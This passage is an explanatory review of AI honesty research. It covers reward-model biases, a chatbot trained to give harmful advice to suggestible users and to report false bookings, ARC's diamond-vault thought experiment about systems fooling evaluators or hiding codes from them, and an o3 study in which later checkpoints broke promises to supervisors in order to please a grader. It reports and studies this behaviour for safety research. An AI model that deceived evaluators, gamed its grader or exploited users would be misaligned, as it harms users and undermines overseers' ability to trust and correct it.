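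Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful advice. The chatbot could read background notes that described each user as independent or easily persuaded. It learned to give harmful advice to the 2% and behave properly with everyone else. In one pair of conversations, a restaurant owner described shouting at his staff and his wife. The chatbot encouraged him to look for the causes of his anger when the notes said he was willing to examine it, but told him to shout more often when they described him as suggestible.

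Training produced the targeting even when the notes did not mention suggestibility. In a follow-up, half the users rewarded harmful advice, and the notes differed only in saying that those users liked red and the others liked blue. When users' opening messages were identical or only subtly different, the chatbot relied on a second exchange to tell them apart, and was less accurate. In those cases, about 75% of its conversations with users who rewarded harm were harmful, as were 20% of its conversations with the others.

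This is more than a general habit of writing persuasively, because the chatbot's behaviour depended on who would be rating it. That also makes the problem harder to find, since an average over ordinary questions will miss behaviour that appears with only one user in fifty. On a standard test of sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right), the chatbot trained with 2% exploitable users scored 0.13, compared with 0.14 before training.

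Neither of the remedies that Williams and colleagues tried was reliable:

- Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harmful therapy advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the sycophancy score, to 0.06, so the chatbot looked safer than the original while still giving harmful advice.
- Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from claiming false successes. But the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by warning someone that watching several subtitled films could be tiring. The filter had trouble recognising this as harmful.

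The experiment cannot show how often training on real users' ratings would produce such a model. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users approve of harmful advice, and their booking tool failed every time. They did show that a model can learn in training to find and exploit a small group of users if such a group exists and something in the conversation identifies it. Williams and colleagues argue that the experiment by Wen and colleagues makes this more credible, since fooling annotators should be harder than fooling users. That support is weaker now that the reading result is in dispute.

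### Length, confidence and agreement

People often explain long-winded or overconfident chatbots by saying that raters like long, confident answers. That explanation holds only if raters do have this preference, the reward model learns it, and training then makes such answers more common.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public ranking. To test the effect of length, they had an AI model pad correct answers to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. The oldest reward model was much better at choosing the correct answer over a wrong one when the correct answer was padded. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and had apparently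 overcorrected.

The preference for confidence was more consistent. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. A policy trained on such a reward would receive a lower reward for admitting doubt, even when the doubt was justified.

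Reward models can also favour answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model could already judge correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that on a significant share of questions containing a misconception, reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with it than to answers that corrected it.

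Writing style had a weaker effect. Each reward model's scores correlated slightly with how closely an answer resembled the typical output of particular AI models, at about 0.1 on average but 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. Fein and colleagues note that the same families of models supply many of the answers on Chatbot Arena and in other public comparison data. A reward model fitted to those votes may therefore learn to favour a familiar style. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists other biases researchers have found, including preferences for redundant blank space and invented supporting details.

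All these tests examine reward models, and Fein and colleagues did not check whether policies trained with those models pick up the same biases. Even a mild preference could have a large effect if training kept applying it. Suppose half of a model's answers are assertive, and raters approve 60% of those but only 50% of equally good cautious ones. If each round reweights answers by approval, as in the earlier example, the assertive share rises to 55% after one round and 86% after ten, unless limits on drift stop the increase sooner.

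The shopping experiment offers direct evidence of amplification because it compared the same model before and after training. When the list did not specify a feature, the share of the Llama 3 model's responses that left the matter open fell from 62% to 10%. Vague wording became more common at the same time, which is compatible with that drop because a vague response can still encourage the customer to buy. "May meet your requirement" does this, whereas "The filter type is not specified" makes clear that the assistant cannot confirm the feature.

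Correcting one bias can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* identifies flattery and expressed confidence as the features most likely to interact with a correction for length. A model that no longer gets extra reward for longer answers might still get it for more flattering or confident ones. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases for length and hedging by removing the pattern corresponding to each bias from a reward model's internal activity. The same method did not work well for agreement, because it also made the reward models less likely to favour users who were right.

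Training on people's preferences can also improve accuracy, as it did in the repaired reading experiment. In that experiment, the reward model could check answers against the story, whereas the simulated shoppers had nothing to check the assistant's claims against. This difference fits the theory of partial observability, in which ratings reward honesty more reliably when the evaluator has independent evidence. But the two experiments also used different models, tasks and training methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

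### The training experiments compared

| Study | Who or what judged during training | What training optimised | Were real people misled? | Did true performance fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading with the general reward | A reward model fitted to people's votes, without the story | Predicted preference | Yes, more often than before training | Slightly, by about 2 points |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | An automatic rule | Passing the two simplest tests | Yes, more often than before training | Hardly changed |
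| Chandna and colleagues, repaired reading task | A reward model fitted to general preference data, with the story | Predicted preference | Not tested | No, accuracy rose by 23 points |
| Liang and colleagues, with the human test from *RLHS* | A simulated customer | Satisfaction before the outcome was known | Yes, but without an untrained model for comparison | Yes, with simulated customers |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Ratings during the conversation | Not tested | Yes, with more harmful advice and false bookings |
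| Han and colleagues | Reward models fitted to users' hearts and annotators' judgements | Predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety | Not measured | Unknown, though predicted helpfulness and safety fell |

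## The diamond vault and the deceived camera

In the shopping experiment, the researchers had the full product list, so they could tell when the assistant was misleading its customers. The diamond vault is a thought experiment about a machine whose developers have nothing to check it against. It comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for ways to keep very capable AI systems honest and safe. Paul Christiano was also first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences.

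### How the vault chooses a plan

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond. It has so many sensors, doors, traps and other moving parts that no person could work out how to use them all against a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them. It chooses what to do in three steps:

1. A predictor takes what the camera shows now and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts the video the camera would record if the vault carried them out.
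2. People watch forecast videos and judge whether the outcome looks good. Developers train another model to predict these judgements, much as they train a reward model in RLHF.
3. A search tries many sequences of actions, and the vault carries out the one whose forecast has the best predicted judgement.

This lets the owners use plans they could never have invented. Some plans are easy to follow, such as closing a door on a robber. Others are so complicated that people can judge them only by the video.

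One of those complicated plans might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture. The forecast would still show a diamond, and people would approve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the camera shows a diamond 97% of the time under the best plan for stopping thieves, and 99.9% of the time under a plan that puts a photograph in front of the lens. The search would pick the second plan, for the same reason that training could favour the robot hand's pose over a real grasp.

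The predictor forecasts the video accurately and the search compares scores, so no part of the system intends to deceive anyone. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) retells the story with a vault that learns by trial and error. A thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens, and people reward the vault for letting him do it. The vault is behaving as it was trained to, because its training rewarded good pictures and the thief's photo provides one.

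### Would more cameras help?

Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent sensors is sensible, but they do not want to rely on them. Extra sensors may stop working once the vault's plans become sophisticated enough, and the researchers want a method that works even in the worst case. They also dislike having people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. Sending someone to look would not necessarily help, since a sufficiently capable system could incapacitate the visitor and write the report itself.

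Christiano himself made a good case for sensors in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*. Tampering with the sensors only has to be harder than protecting the diamond. Developers could install many overlapping sensors, pay people to look for weaknesses and use other AI systems to help. Reviewers could also reject any plan that might plausibly involve tampering. He finds it hard to imagine a human rebellion succeeding today without leaving a trace. For an actual vault, these measures are surely where to start, and a simple improvement to the picture was enough to fix the robot hand.

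He still worries about what the predictor is forecasting. A "sensor reading" may in practice be whatever ends up in a file in a data centre, and a system that can rewrite the file can make all the readings agree. He also finds it frightening to depend on defenders staying stronger than machines that would tamper if they could.

Christiano's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, published by the Alignment Research Center, describes a problem with investigating afterwards. Suppose an AI proposes experiments to reveal whether anyone has tampered with the vault. It might propose actions that themselves tamper with the vault, producing alarming evidence even if the vault was fine. Investigators could respond by counting only evidence that takes few steps to produce, but thorough tampering may take longer to expose. In Christiano's example, tampering for 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to undo.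 A 200-step attempt therefore takes 10 steps to expose. A 3,100-step attempt takes 300, which is longer than tampering with an untouched vault from scratch, so the badly compromised vault would look safer than the untouched one.

### Asking the predictor

To forecast that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief covers the lens, the predictor has to take the cover into account. Its internal calculations should therefore contain information about the theft, even though the video doesn't show it. Christiano and colleagues propose adding a second output, called the reporter, that uses the same calculations to answer questions in ordinary language. Before approving a plan, evaluators would ask, "Is the diamond still there?" If the reporter answered no, they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

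Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a reporter to report what the predictor has learned about things evaluators cannot see. Developers can't train the reporter directly on the hardest cases, because evaluators would often label them wrongly. The natural approach is to train it while a weak AI runs the vault. The weak AI's plans are simple and its attempts at tampering are obvious, so evaluators can label every case correctly. Developers then hope the reporter will stay honest when a stronger AI makes the plans.

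To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the evaluators both use Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which ones depend on which, with probabilities attached. Given some evidence, it yields probabilities for everything else. An evaluator's network might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Two kinds of reporter could learn to answer questions about the diamond:

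- A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the evaluator's. It finds the points occupied by the diamond, checks whether they are inside the vault and answers accordingly.
- A human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor. It then works out what an evaluator would conclude from them and gives that answer.

The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let z be everything the predictor represents about an outcome, v(z) the video of it, and a the vault's actions:

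direct translator's answer = T(z)

human simulator's answer = H(a, v(z))

T is the translation and H is the evaluator's reasoning. If the real diamond and a perfect fake produce the same video, and the actions don't look suspicious to the evaluator, H gives the same answer in both cases, but T can give different answers because z differs.

| What happens | What evaluators can tell | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" | Used in training? |
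|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | It is gone | No | No | Yes |
| A robber covers the lens with a crooked photo | Someone has tampered with the camera | No | No | Yes |
| A robber leaves a perfect fake | It seems safe | No | Yes | No |

Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so the developers cannot tell from training scores which one they have. If it is the human simulator, the search will still favour plans that fool people, because the reporter will approve them too.

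### Why one wrong label matters

The table assumes evaluators never make a mistake in training. Suppose instead that one perfect fake gets into a set of 10,000 examples and evaluators label it "yes". The direct translator now matches 9,999 labels, but the human simulator matches all 10,000. Training that rewards agreement with the labels therefore gives the simulator an advantage.

The damage comes from mistakes that follow from the evidence evaluators had, because simulating their reasoning predicts those mistakes. It doesn't predict a random slip, such as pressing the wrong button, so a slip would not have this effect.

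Christiano and colleagues think developers could manage this problem. Evaluators could label only the cases they are sure about, with an AI critic pointing out what they might have missed. Developers could recheck the few examples with an unusually large influence on the reporter. And if training already favoured the direct translator for another reason, such as simplicity, a few bad labels might not change the outcome. Christiano and colleagues therefore concentrate on what would make training produce the direct translator when all the labels are right.

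### Builder and breaker

They approach this as a game. A "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter. A "breaker" then describes a possible world, which need not be likely, where that training would produce a dishonest reporter. The builder can object that such a world is inconsistent or could not exist. If the objection fails, the builder needs a new proposal.

One early proposal is to have a person run the vault, try to fool other people and then label the results truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer considers numbers 12, 17 and 90, and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer would get the answer wrong, which gives the direct translator an advantage. The breaker replies with a better simulator, which checks all 100 weaknesses and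 so gets every training answer right. It would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

#### Penalising complexity

A human simulator must contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator only has to encode how the predictor represents things like diamonds. A penalty for complexity might therefore favour the translator. But the simulator's complexity depends on the evaluator's model of the world and stays the same however large the predictor becomes, while the translator may have to grow. If the predictor represents the room as atoms, or as the fields of fundamental physics, translating its state into "two people are in the room" could be more complex than simulating an evaluator. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't particularly realistic, but they think other mismatches between human and machine concepts could have the same effect.

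#### Requiring continuity

Sam Marks's proposal, described in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, relies on abrupt changes in a human simulator's answers. A robber might, for example, steal the diamond behind a screen that shows a film of the room. The robber takes one second to put up the screen on the first attempt and half as long on each later one. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the camera's video, so evaluators don't see it happen. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, and a direct translator's answer is "gone" for both, but a human simulator's answer changes from "gone" to "safe". Developers could penalise a reporter for large changes in its answers between nearly identical situations.

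Measuring how much the world has changed is difficult because developers would have to compare the predictor's internal states, which might not change smoothly with the world. For example, a predictor might store its information as sentences, where adding the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. An honest translation could then change sharply after a small change in the internal state, and the penalty could favour the simulator.

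#### Being useful to another AI

The most common idea among the winning proposals was to reward the reporter for helping a second AI system. Developers could train the second system to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers, and reward the reporter when the guesses are good. The direct translator's answers should reveal more about that state than answers based only on the video, because they depend on what really happened.

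A reporter could pass on this information in a code unrelated to what its answers mean, for instance through its choice of words. Restricting it to a few fixed answers and checking them for consistency would block the simplest codes. But the Alignment Research Center points out that the video leaves some questions open, and the reporter could use its answers to those as a code. In the Center's extreme example, a reporter asked what is happening on the dark side of the moon could give whatever answers carried the most information. Developers can avoid questions about the moon, but the video also leaves open whether anyone has tampered with the camera. That is the question that matters, and the reporter's answer to it could become part of the code.

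### The prize

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to play the builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy. A proposal could win without solving the problem if it survived all the counterexamples already published, so that ARC would need a new one to defeat it.

ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. It also gave 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, bringing the total to $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 offered for a previously unconsidered idea that seemed especially promising or hard to break. ARC accepted none of the proposals as a solution. In its results post, it sorted about 90% of them into families and gave counterexamples to each family. Most proposals explored approaches ARC had already considered, although several contained ideas new to its researchers.

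The prizes show limited progress. To defeat the winning proposals, ARC had to make its imagined worlds more hostile. For example, the code hidden in answers about tampering works only if the reporter can compute it with little computation, which ARC calls a substantive additional assumption. A proposal that fails only under several such assumptions might work well in practice, but the contest did not test any of the proposals on a trained model.

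### A possible failure may not be a likely one

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) agrees with this objection. In ARC's post on counterexamples, Christiano claims only that the failures are possible, and the prize announcement says they "may or may not come up in practice". He studies the worst case because a method that works on systems about as capable as people might fail soon after systems become more capable, leaving little time to find another. Researchers can also test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. These are good reasons to look for a method that always works, but they don't make any particular failure more probable, and the absence of a worst-case solution is not evidence that ordinary training usually produces human simulators.

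If Christiano and colleagues had to deal with a powerful system at short notice, they would settle for a weaker method. They would train many reporters on different data and with different penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. Only one reporter would have to be honest about a given theft. The method would fail if training rewarded some reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with the rest.

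Even ARC's researchers were unsure whether a worst-case solution exists. Christiano put the chance at perhaps 50% in the 2021 report. His co-author Mark Xu put it at about a third in April 2022, in a comment that Astral Codex Ten quotes.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted in the same article, raises the opposite objection, which implies that ARC's worst case is too mild. He expects that an AI system could become far more capable very quickly and develop concepts that its reporter cannot interpret. If the reporter's abilities grew just as fast, developers would have to keep it honest through that sudden change.

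### What it means for the predictor to "know"

The proposal depends on the predictor knowing about the theft, but nobody has precisely defined what it means for a neural network to know something. Christiano and colleagues reply that they don't need a definition yet. They count a counterexample only when the case is clear: the question is about something concrete, evaluators would understand the true answer, and the predictor's forecast is accurate because some part of its calculation tracks the relevant fact. For example, a predictor would qualify if it correctly forecast a convincing picture of a diamond because it had calculated the effects of swapping the real diamond for a fake. A case where nanomachines replace the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years would not be a central example.

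This works for judging proposals on paper, but it doesn't show that real predictors will represent thefts in a form that anything could translate. Christiano later used a test for prime numbers to illustrate how they might not. The Fermat test takes a whole number n, picks a smaller number a and checks whether dividing aⁿ by n leaves the remainder a. Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers, whatever the choice of a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. Someone who searches for numbers that pass the test and also have some property that is rare among primes may end up with a Carmichael number, and the test won't distinguish it from a prime.

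A predictor could be like the Fermat test. It might predict that the camera will show a diamond both when the diamond is safe and when it is gone, without calculating anything that readily separates the two cases. No reward for honesty would then help, because the reporter would have no practical way to learn the difference. Mathematicians eventually found tests that catch Carmichael numbers, so the example shows only that such a distinction can be hard to find.

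The Alignment Research Center is reluctant to rule out a failure of ELK on the grounds that such a predictor doesn't know about the theft, because "knowledge" is still so vague and the owner would lose the diamond either way. That is a reasonable position on safety, but it weakens the original argument, because an accurate forecast makes it likely that the predictor contains information about the theft without guaranteeing that a reporter can extract it.

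### Honesty may be easier to learn

The predictor has already located the diamond, so a direct translator only has to look up the result, while a human simulator has to reason through the evidence again from an evaluator's point of view. If training tends to find the solution that takes less computation, it might produce an honest reporter without any special effort.

Christiano and colleagues take this possibility seriously and consider penalising computing time to make it more likely. They find this more promising than penalising complexity, because a translator can reuse the predictor's work. But in some cases it may be quicker to compute what people will believe than what is true. Suppose a robber first alters the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. Once the predictor has established that the robber controls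 the camera, a reporter can predict that evaluators will think the diamond is safe. Determining whether it really is safe takes longer, because the predictor must first compute what the robber does next. A penalty on computing time could therefore favour a reporter that stops early and reports what evaluators will believe.

A simulator may also need fewer resources than it seems to. A predictor that forecasts scenes with people in them already needs a model of how people behave, and the reporter might be able to reuse that model too.

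Which reporter is easier to learn probably depends on how closely the predictor's concepts match human ones, and Christiano and colleagues accept that large language models may mostly use familiar concepts. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* sets out a later approach, which checks whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. It also suggests small experiments, including one in which a robot in a simple grid world can trap a thief or push diamond-coloured rocks in front of the cameras. Christiano sees "very little reason" to expect the human simulator to be easier to learn in worlds like this. If training produced an honest reporter there, that would be encouraging, but it would not show what happens when the predictor's concepts are much harder to translate into human ones.

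## Whether training can produce honest answers about what evaluators cannot see

ARC took proposals for training an honest reporter one family at a time and looked for flaws in each. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, under certain conditions, feedback on a system's answers cannot guarantee honesty, even if all of the feedback is correct. The result is less final than the title suggests, because a method that cannot guarantee honesty might still produce it most of the time.

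### Truthful answers and honest answers

An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the system represents as most likely. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they wrongly report an offside and he repeats it, he is honest but not truthful. Another referee has perfect linesmen but believes they have taken bribes, so he honestly but wrongly overrules a correct call.

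The first referee lacked information, and the second had a bad picture of how the world works. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a system has enough information and is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly its truthful ones. This matters because developers usually can't read a system's beliefs and so can't reward honesty directly, but they can reward correct answers when they know the answers themselves. Even a system that sometimes gets things wrong will get the most reward by giving its best guess. Rewarding truth should therefore encourage honesty, as long as whoever gives the reward knows the truth.

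### The code-checking example

Suppose developers train a system to judge whether programs are correct, using labels from an engineer. The training programs are simple enough that the engineer labels them all correctly. Two policies fit this data perfectly. One reports whether the program is correct, and the other reports what the engineer would conclude. Their answers differ when the system is later given programs with subtle bugs that the engineer would miss. Friedl and colleagues call the second policy an evaluation simulator. This is a broader name for the human simulator in the diamond vault example, since the evaluator need not be a person.

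Their first theorem covers training in which the engineer does make mistakes and the system can learn to predict them. Suppose the system is almost certain that a program has a timing bug, and the engineer labels nine out of ten programs with such bugs "correct". The system gets a reward of 1 for matching the engineer's label and 0 otherwise. Its average reward is about 0.9 for answering "correct" and about 0.1 for answering "incorrect".

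Friedl and colleagues prove that every "robustly capable" system, meaning one that earns the highest possible average reward in every situation under consideration, will then be dishonest. To earn that reward, it has to give the engineer's likely answer. An earlier theorem by two of the researchers implies that such a system must also have an accurate model of the world, so it represents the program as faulty while calling it correct.

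A mistake counts as learnable only if the system's best guess about the engineer's label differs from its best guess about the truth. If the engineer missed timing bugs 40% of the time, and the system couldn't predict when, the honest answer, "incorrect", would still earn the higher reward, 0.6 on average. If the engineer missed them only in long programs, the system could learn to give false answers about long programs with timing bugs. The theorem also doesn't cover a system that falls short of the maximum reward, perhaps because it never learned what the engineer misses.

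The second theorem supposes that the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The proof takes four steps:

1. Define two goals. One gives a point for the true answer, and the other gives a point for the engineer's answer.
2. In training the engineer is always right, so the same answers earn full marks under both goals.
3. On programs with subtle bugs the engineer is wrong, so a system pursuing the second goal gives false answers.
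4. That system had a perfect record in training. If the training method is indifferent between systems with perfect records, it may produce this one.

### What the conditions leave open

The theorem depends mostly on the condition of indifference. By the paper's definition, a training method is indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. The theorem therefore implies that developers cannot be sure of getting an honest system if a perfect training record is their only reason to expect one. It does not give the probability of getting a simulator instead, and it would hold whether one training run in a million produced a simulator or nearly all of them did.

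Friedl and colleagues point out that the lemma behind their theorem is not specific to honesty, and much the same argument applies to any kind of learning from examples. A classifier trained on photographs of cats could label cats correctly until 2030 and call them dogs from then on, and nothing in its training data would rule this out. Nobody expects this to happen, because training tends to find simpler rules. For the vault, the outcome depends on whether training tends to favour the direct translator, and the theorem gives no evidence either way.

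The abstract describes the result more broadly, as covering every feedback-based method that depends only on a system's behaviour. But a method that uses only behaviour as feedback can still favour honest systems, because of the network's design or the way the learning algorithm searches. If developers knew of such a tendency, the method would no longer be indifferent and the theorem would not apply.

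Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so ARC's worry about a predictor that represents a room as atoms doesn't arise. The ambiguity remains even when translation is trivial, but there is then less reason to expect training to settle on the simulator.

Developers could also use feedback that depends on how the system computed its answer, which requires some way of reading its internals. Friedl and colleagues suggest this as a research direction but offer no solution.

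### Tests with faked measurements

Roger and colleagues built an early set of tests for such methods in 2023. Each test has trusted examples, in which the measurements always match the truth, and untrusted examples, in which they sometimes don't match. A language model first learns to predict the measurements. Researchers then try to turn it into a detector that separates real successes from fake ones, where every measurement looks good but the outcome is bad. They have no true labels for the untrusted examples during training.

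| Dataset | What the detector must establish | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a diamond is still in a list after a "protector" and a "robber" have run their code | The vault's greatest shine, greatest hardness and printed description | Four techniques beat the simplest methods |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI's plan will really earn its profit target | GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find in three checks | The best technique was far from perfect |
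| Text properties | Whether a text meets a stated condition | Three features of an edited version of the text | The best technique beat the simplest methods but fell well short of the ceiling |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | The results of its test cases | No technique came close to the ceiling |

The ceiling is the performance of a detector trained on the true labels. The paper's text and summary table conflict on how close the four techniques came to that ceiling in the diamond test.

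In one fake success from the diamond test, the robber takes the diamond and leaves behind a rock of the same hardness. The protector has already changed the code that reports the vault's shine and description, so the hardness, shine and description readings all indicate a diamond.

On the stories, the simplest methods, including ARC's starting point of training only on cases that people can label correctly, either failed or tended to rank fake successes above real ones. A detector trained on the true labels was almost perfect, so the task was not too hard for the model. Correct labels on easy cases did not produce correct answers on harder ones, which is modest evidence that the second theorem describes a practical problem. It doesn't show that the detector trained on easy cases had learned to simulate an evaluator.

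The technique that worked best on the stories and the text properties looks for traces of failed tampering. If someone fakes one measurement but not the others, the readings disagree. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish these inconsistent examples from trusted ones, hoping it would also recognise tampering that had fooled every measurement. The method works only if some tampering attempts fail visibly, and a very capable system might make few such mistakes.

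Function correctness is the most realistic of the four tests, but its results are the hardest to interpret. The model predicted the measurements poorly, with an AUROC of 0.77 for individual test cases, compared with 0.97 for individual readings in the diamond test. The detectors may therefore have failed because the model had no knowledge for them to find. In all four tests, the researchers created the fake successes themselves, so the tests measure how well a detector works, not how often training leads a model to tamper.

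### Checking for the normal reason

ARC's later approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, does not use a reporter. Developers would collect situations in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. They would then look for an explanation of how the predictor's calculations lead it to forecast a picture of a diamond in those situations. When the predictor also forecasts a picture of a diamond for a new plan, they would check whether the same explanation accounts for that forecast. If it doesn't, they would treat the plan as suspect.

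For example, a predictor that models physics might forecast a steady picture because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. The Alignment Research Center imagines a robber who swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of the video. The picture stays the same, but the arrangement of atoms was not stable, so the usual explanation fails. The explanation would fail even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. Atoms normally stay in place because they withstand small disturbances, but here a huge disturbance happened to leave the arrangement unchanged.

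The check doesn't require anyone to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones or label examples of tampering. Because its result also depends on how the system arrived at its forecast, it can distinguish two systems that behave identically in training, so the second theorem doesn't rule it out.

Many of the vault's good plans are also unfamiliar, so a detector can't just flag whatever is new. It has to allow unusual reasons for the diamond being safe while flagging unusual reasons for it appearing on camera, and both kinds of reason affect the same forecast.

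Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried a practical version. Quirky models are language models fine-tuned to give systematically wrong answers in certain contexts. The researchers trained detectors to flag cases where a model's internal activity differed substantially from its activity on the training examples. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers think the technique may be good enough when little is at stake. It falls well short of what ARC wants, because the detectors measure how unusual the activity is without explaining why the model gave its answer.

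The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) full plan requires a precise definition of an explanation, a way to use explanations to tell one cause from another, and a way to find explanations in large networks. When ARC described the plan, it thought there was a good chance that finding them would prove impossible. It has since turned to a more basic problem. *Competing with sampling* describes ARC's goal for 2025, which is to predict a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. Anyone who understood why a network behaves as it does should be able to do this.

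Progress so far is at an early stage:

- In experiments on small language models with one to four layers, methods that used the models' internals beat simple random sampling. But according to *Low probability estimation*, more sophisticated methods that treated the models as black boxes did better still.
- The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate a network's average output without running it once. For wide networks the estimates are more accurate than sampling, but these networks have random weights and have not learned anything.
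- The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists ingredients the plan still needs, among them a way to handle real-world data and a definition of the behaviour that developers want to reward.

In the 2026 post *Returning to ARC*, ARC's new executive director estimates a 10% chance that the organisation will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He still expects explanations to help developers base rewards on the causes of what they observe, as in the diamond example. But ARC has spent little time on this recently, because finding explanations at all is probably the main obstacle.

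### Does training favour following the grader?

Two AI systems that behave identically in training may behave differently if they come to represent the grader, the process that scores their outputs, as rewarding something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which used an automated grader and included no safety training. The study, by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, examined whether the later versions' behaviour depended more on what they represented the grader as rewarding.

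They changed each version's beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. For a second copy, they swapped the preferences. The measure is the difference between the copies:

grader gap = how often the model uses style A when the grader prefers A − how often it uses A when the grader prefers B

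The other party always prefers the opposite style to the grader's. Without this conflict, a model might adopt the grader's style because it infers that users want it too. Models made this kind of inference in early trials.

The clearest result concerns honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who want honesty, and the other set reversed these. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

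| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. For coding style, the researchers averaged the results of 14 tests on four versions of the model. The gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leaders or a fictional European law. Results for conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply learned the documents better. The trend was strong on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two.

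Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time. On the other three tests, it wrongly suggested that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They also tested a model whose training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had taught it to cheat on coding tests. Its average grader gap on one feature of coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

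All the evidence of a trend comes from a single training run, and the documents may have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. The results still make the possibility raised by the second theorem harder to dismiss, because the later model mostly followed the grader when the grader's preferences conflicted with the developers'. In ordinary training, following the grader and following the developers can look the same.

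Evidence also comes from models' internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports on two Claude models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model represented a grader, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, probes detected different internal patterns depending on how easy a training environment was to exploit, and the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone because it shows that the model was using the information.

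These methods did better than the probe that failed on the persuasive models trained by Wen and colleagues, but they were looking for a representation of the grader, which doesn't show whether a particular answer is false. To give researchers a harder target, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits the biases of reward models and conceals this.

The o3 experiment is only indirect evidence about human evaluators. The documents stated outright what an automated grader would reward, while a human simulator would have to predict what a person will believe from the evidence they have. People also disagree and notice different things, which may make their judgements harder to predict than a program's. However, the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues learned to identify which of its simulated users would reward harmful advice.

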